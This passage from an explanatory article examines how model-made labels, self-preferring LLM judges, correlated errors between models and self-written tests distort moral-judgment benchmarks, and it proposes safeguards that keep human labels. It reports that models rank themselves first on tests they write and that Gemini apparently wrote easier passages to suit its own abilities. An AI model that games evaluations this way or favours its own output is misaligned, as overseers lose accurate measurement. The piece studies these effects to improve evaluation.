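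measured score = (1 − *c*) × agreement with people + *c* × agreement with the source model

Suppose model X agrees with people on 80% of items and with the source model on 95%, perhaps because the same company trained both. Model Y agrees with people on 83% and with the source model on 80%, so Y predicts human judgment better.

| Share of labels from the source model | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
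| 0 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| 9% | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| 17% | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 30% | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| 100% | 95.0 | 80.0 |

The order flips when

*c* = human gap / (human gap + source gap) = 3 / (3 + 15) = 0.17

A small difference between two models is therefore easy to reverse. If Y were 10 points better than X at matching people, the order would flip only at 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%.

The same formula works for suggested labels if *c* is the share of annotators who would have chosen a different label but adopt the suggested one. This is how GPT-4 could seem to improve in Schroeder's experiment even though its answers stayed the same.

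In the formula, *c* is the share of reference labels, which can differ from the share of individual answers when annotators vote. Suppose a fifth of all answers come from a chatbot that disagrees with most people, and five answers decide each label. If people are unanimous, their view still wins the vote 94% of the time. If 80% of people hold the majority view, it wins 75% of the time, down from 94% without the chatbot. If 60% hold it, it wins 46% of the time, down from 68%. The chatbot can therefore have little effect on a score for clear cases but a large effect on a score for contested cases from the same corpus.

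A researcher who sees only the measured scores can work backwards:

agreement with people = (measured score − *c* × agreement with the source model) / (1 − *c*)

She can find each model's agreement with the source by running the suspected chatbot on the same items, but she also needs the contamination rate, *c*. Suppose X scores 84.5 and Y scores 82.1. If *c* is 9%, X agrees with people on 83.5% of items and Y on 82.3%. If *c* is one-third, the figures are 79.3% and 83.2%. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on *c*, which few datasets report.

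### Whether models prefer their own writing

Model-made labels are a particular concern when a model grades free text, such as a rationale, because it may favor text that it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model summarized 2,000 news articles, then chose between its own summary and one by a person or another model. All three favored their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The better the researchers trained models to recognize their own text, the more the models preferred it.

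Some of this apparent self-preference may be confusion. A judge that can't tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes choose its own bad answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and comparing how often the judge chose each. When they reran four earlier studies this way, only 51% of the reported cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

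The results varied a lot between models. On one set of everyday requests, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers an average vote probability of 43.5%, which was 22.9 points higher than it gave other models' inferior answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B gave its own inferior answers 41.4%, slightly less than it gave those of other models.

For open-ended requests, the researchers used a majority vote of three other models to decide which answer was worse. If those three had the same preferences as the judge model, the test would have counted some of the judge's bias as good judgment.

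Models seem to share tastes. In a 2025 experiment, Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose the model-written text much more often than human judges did. The same five models had written the model-written descriptions, so *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested whether each especially favored its own. The advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

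The reanalysis could easily have missed an advantage of three points or less, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, although the calculations use public data that anyone can check. If the result holds for moral rationales, excluding a judge model's own output would remove little of the bias, because the judge would also favor other models' rationales over human ones.

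### Shared errors

A one-word verdict such as "bad" has no style, so a taste for model-written prose matters little there. But two models can still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this for multiple-choice questions with a formula similar to Krippendorff's alpha:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

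The expected agreement is how often two models would match if they were equally accurate but made their mistakes independently. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3, or 0.653. If they in fact give the same answer 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

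Goel's team then had nine models grade other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models give similar, correct answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was between 0.35 and 0.65.

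One pair of grades reverses a ranking, much as in the example of X and Y. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters graded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. The study shows a correlation between similarity and higher grades, so other factors could contribute.

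Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, each only with models from other developers, and found that more capable models also made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if both were accurate overall. Better models therefore don't necessarily make more independent judges.

Newer evidence suggests the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same six of 46 questions, and GPT-4.1 and Claude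 were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. That sample is too small to measure how common such errors are.

All these questions have correct answers, so the researchers could see when the models were wrong together. With moral verdicts, researchers need human judgments to see when models depart together from what people think. Judging by the overlaps that Machidon and colleagues found, a model's moral reasons would score about twice as high against another model's reasons as against people's.

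Combining several models helps only a little. Russo and colleagues compared the share of forum readers who found an act acceptable with the share of "acceptable" answers from a model. The best single models were off by 0.25 on average, and a panel drawn from ten models was off by 0.22. The error on the most divisive dilemmas was 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.30 for the panel.

### When a model writes the test

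A model can also gain an advantage by writing the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write test passages in languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the passages into English, and the model that wrote each test graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first when it was the grader.

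To isolate the effect of writing the test, the researchers had an independent program do the grading. Claude then ranked 0.09 places higher on its own test than on the others' tests, compared with 0.55 places when it also did the grading. GPT-4.1's advantage was 0.24 places with the independent grader and 0.29 without it.

Each model's passages resembled one another, even though the instructions asked for variety. More than a fifth of Gemini's passages repeated phrases excessively. Selecting more varied passages reduced the bias, but by different amounts for different models. The models also wrote easier passages when they had to supply a translation at the same time. In Bemba, an independent error score for Gemini fell from 8.49 to 2.73, which suggests that it avoided sentences it couldn't translate.

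Moral scenarios written by models may have a similar gap. A model is unlikely to write a dilemma that depends on a detail whose moral importance it would miss, so its test will tend to leave out cases it would misjudge. GPT-4, for example, wrote the clear-cut half of MoralChoice and was then one of the models tested on it.

The advantage is probably smaller for English scenarios than for passages in Bemba, because models write more varied text in languages they know well. Models also don't always do better on tests they wrote themselves. *Silencer* (2025) tested models on mathematics and language questions that models had written and found that some models had a negative bias.

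### Verdicts from online forums

Researchers who distrust paid answers can use verdicts from forums such as r/AmItheAsshole, where people post for free and so don't have a crowdworker's reason to rush. Two recent studies used data from the forum from a time when chatbots had been widely available for well over a year. Russo's team collected 22,451 posts and 684,360 comments from July to December 2024, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their posts from January to March 2025.

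Only AI-written comments add to *c*, because their verdicts are model-made. If a chatbot writes the post and people judge it, the verdicts are still human, though nobody has labeled the scenario as model-written.

The highest estimates for this forum concern posts, and they are weak. Datomancer's *how much of reddit is just ai slop* (2025), a blog post, says that AI "potentially" wrote 23% of the forum's posts. A detector that wrongly flagged a fifth of human posts would produce most of that figure even if AI had written none of them. Stan Ventures, a marketing site, reports that Reddit moderators think people may have written or "enhanced" nearly half of all submissions with AI tools. That estimate is the moderators' impression, and it includes submissions edited with Grammarly, which may only have corrected the grammar.

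The best measurement covers Reddit more broadly. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector on posts and comments made between 2022 and 2024 in 51 communities, including r/AITAH, a sister forum where people also ask whether they behaved badly. Machine-written comments were rare overall but reached 8.5% in r/teenagers in one month. Discussion forums had the lowest rates, possibly because people go there to give their own opinions.

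These figures are probably too low. La Cava and colleagues counted only comments that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written, and they dropped the roughly three-quarters of comments shorter than 250 tokens (about 190 words). Many forum verdicts are a sentence or two long, so this method would miss them. But the team also reports consistently high use in r/teenagers over a period that began ten months before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that some of the flags were false alarms. No published study seems to have measured the share of AI-written verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole.

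Models can also affect forum data after researchers have collected it. Russo's team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and then guess whether each one came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified. The team also tested GPT-4o-mini, which tied with other OpenAI models for the best single-model score. Its role in preparing the test may not have affected that result, but the design can't rule out an effect.

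The same study's comparison of moral values has a related weakness. The team used Kaleido, which Sorensen and colleagues had trained on GPT-4's lists of values, to extract the values mentioned in human comments. If Kaleido overlooks values that GPT-4 seldom lists, the study would understate how varied the human reasons were, and the real gap between people and models could be even wider than reported.

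Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write altered versions of the posts, so they left it out of the models they tested.

### Repeated training on model output

Norms collected from the web also feed back into later models. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on monthly samples of newly archived web pages from August 2022 to May 2025. By mid-2025, it classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. These texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other texts were, and their average positive sentiment score was about twice as high. A corpus of norms collected from such pages might contain fewer harsh judgments than people make. The study didn't examine moral content, though, and found no significant evidence that the web had become less accurate or less varied in style.

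Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can degrade when each is trained on the previous one's output, an effect called model collapse. They began with a small model trained on Wikipedia text. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models produced nonsense.

That same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the experiment had discarded the human data after the first round. When they kept the original data and added each model's output to it, the models' errors stopped growing. Developers are more likely to add new text to their data than to throw the old text away, so complete collapse seems unlikely. Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether the problem also arises when the output comes from many different models.

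Models can avoid collapse and still underreport minority views. Suppose 20% of people think an act is fine, and every model gives that verdict half as often as its training data does. If each model trains only on the previous one's output, the minority share in the models' answers falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. If half of each model's training data is human and the other half comes from the previous model, the minority share settles at about 13% in the data and about 7% in the models' answers, which is a third of the share among people.

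A model trained on this narrower text and tested on norms from the same web could score well because the same views are missing from both. Dolezal's team expects little effect on later training stages, which mostly use newly created data. This is only partly reassuring for moral behavior, because models generate some of that new data, as in Constitutional AI.

### When circular evaluation is harmless

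Some tests need a model's own verdict as the reference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each model's verdict on an altered post with its verdict on the original. Trivial edits, such as a changed location, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of the models' ordinary inconsistency. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. This comparison needed no human labels, but people still had to check that the edits preserved the moral conflict. Two reviewers examined 100 altered posts and found that the conflict was preserved in all of them.

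Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations, 28 of which tested consistency. A company can also test consistency when it updates a chatbot, by checking which verdicts differ from the previous version's, but a consistent model's verdicts can still differ from people's.

Circularity is also fairly harmless in tests of whether a chatbot follows a company's written principle, because the standard is the rule, not people's opinions. The main risk is that a judge model from the same family as the chatbot misreads the rule in the same way. Circularity becomes a problem again if the company presents a 95% compliance rate as evidence that people agree with the chatbot's morals.

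Contaminated labels can also separate very different models. In the earlier example, a 15-point advantage in agreement with the source can offset a deficit of at most 6.4 points in agreement with people when *c* is 0.3. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that leading models can reliably benchmark open-source ones when the quality gap is large. A developer can't rely on contaminated labels to choose between two models that are three points apart.

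### Keeping human judgments in the score

Corpora collected before ChatGPT's release, such as Social Chemistry 101 and Scruples, contain almost no chatbot answers. But they are dated, and developers may have trained models on them, a widespread risk given that 66 of the 69 evaluations in Snoswell's survey used fixed test cases. These corpora are most useful as a second test. If a model does much better on a 2026 corpus than on a 2020 one, the newer labels may contain model output, although human norms may also have changed or the newer items may be easier.

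**Supervised samples.** One option is to score the models only on items that people judged under supervision. Separating close competitors this way takes many judgments. If only one of X and Y matches the human answer on 15% of items, about 640 judgments would give a margin of error of ±3 points on the gap between their scores, which is as large as the gap itself. Halving the margin would take about 2,500.

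**Separate sources.** If a model must write the scenarios, a different one should grade the answers, and neither should be among the models tested. This keeps models from directly favoring their own output, but they may still share errors and tastes. Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee that they are independent, so a project could measure how similar each tested model is to the source and publish the result beside its score. If the project wants to claim that models agree with people, people should supply the labels.

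**Ranges of acceptable answers.** Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing whether a verdict is reasonable, as only ten of the 69 evaluations did, instead of whether it matches a single answer. For the refused dish, both "bad" and "OK" would pass. This standard should withstand some contamination. If a fifth of the answers come from a chatbot that always chooses "bad", the share of "OK" falls from 40% to 32%, but "OK" remains in the acceptable range. The standard wouldn't help if model-made labels had replaced all the human answers.

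All these checks are easier if the dataset records which steps a model performed. Żatuchin's paper, for example, states that Claude edited the language and drew the figures by script, and that no AI tool labeled or generated the data. A moral norm corpus needs this information for each item, or at least for each batch.

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Situation | Who wrote it and when, and any model that wrote, rewrote or filtered it |
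| Annotation form | The question, and any suggested label that annotators saw |
| Answers | The platform, the date, the rules on AI use and any suspected chatbot answers |
| Reference label | How many human and model answers went into it, and how the project combined them |
| Scoring | Any model that graded free text, and whether the project also tested that model or a close relative |

With such a record, a later researcher could leave out every item that a tested model helped produce, or estimate *c* and correct the scores.

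A record can still miss chatbot use that workers hide. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the web may need cryptographic proof of human origin, similar to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about a file's history. Such a signature could show which account submitted a rationale and when, but not whether the worker typed it while reading a chatbot's answer on her phone, so the project would still need samples collected under supervision.
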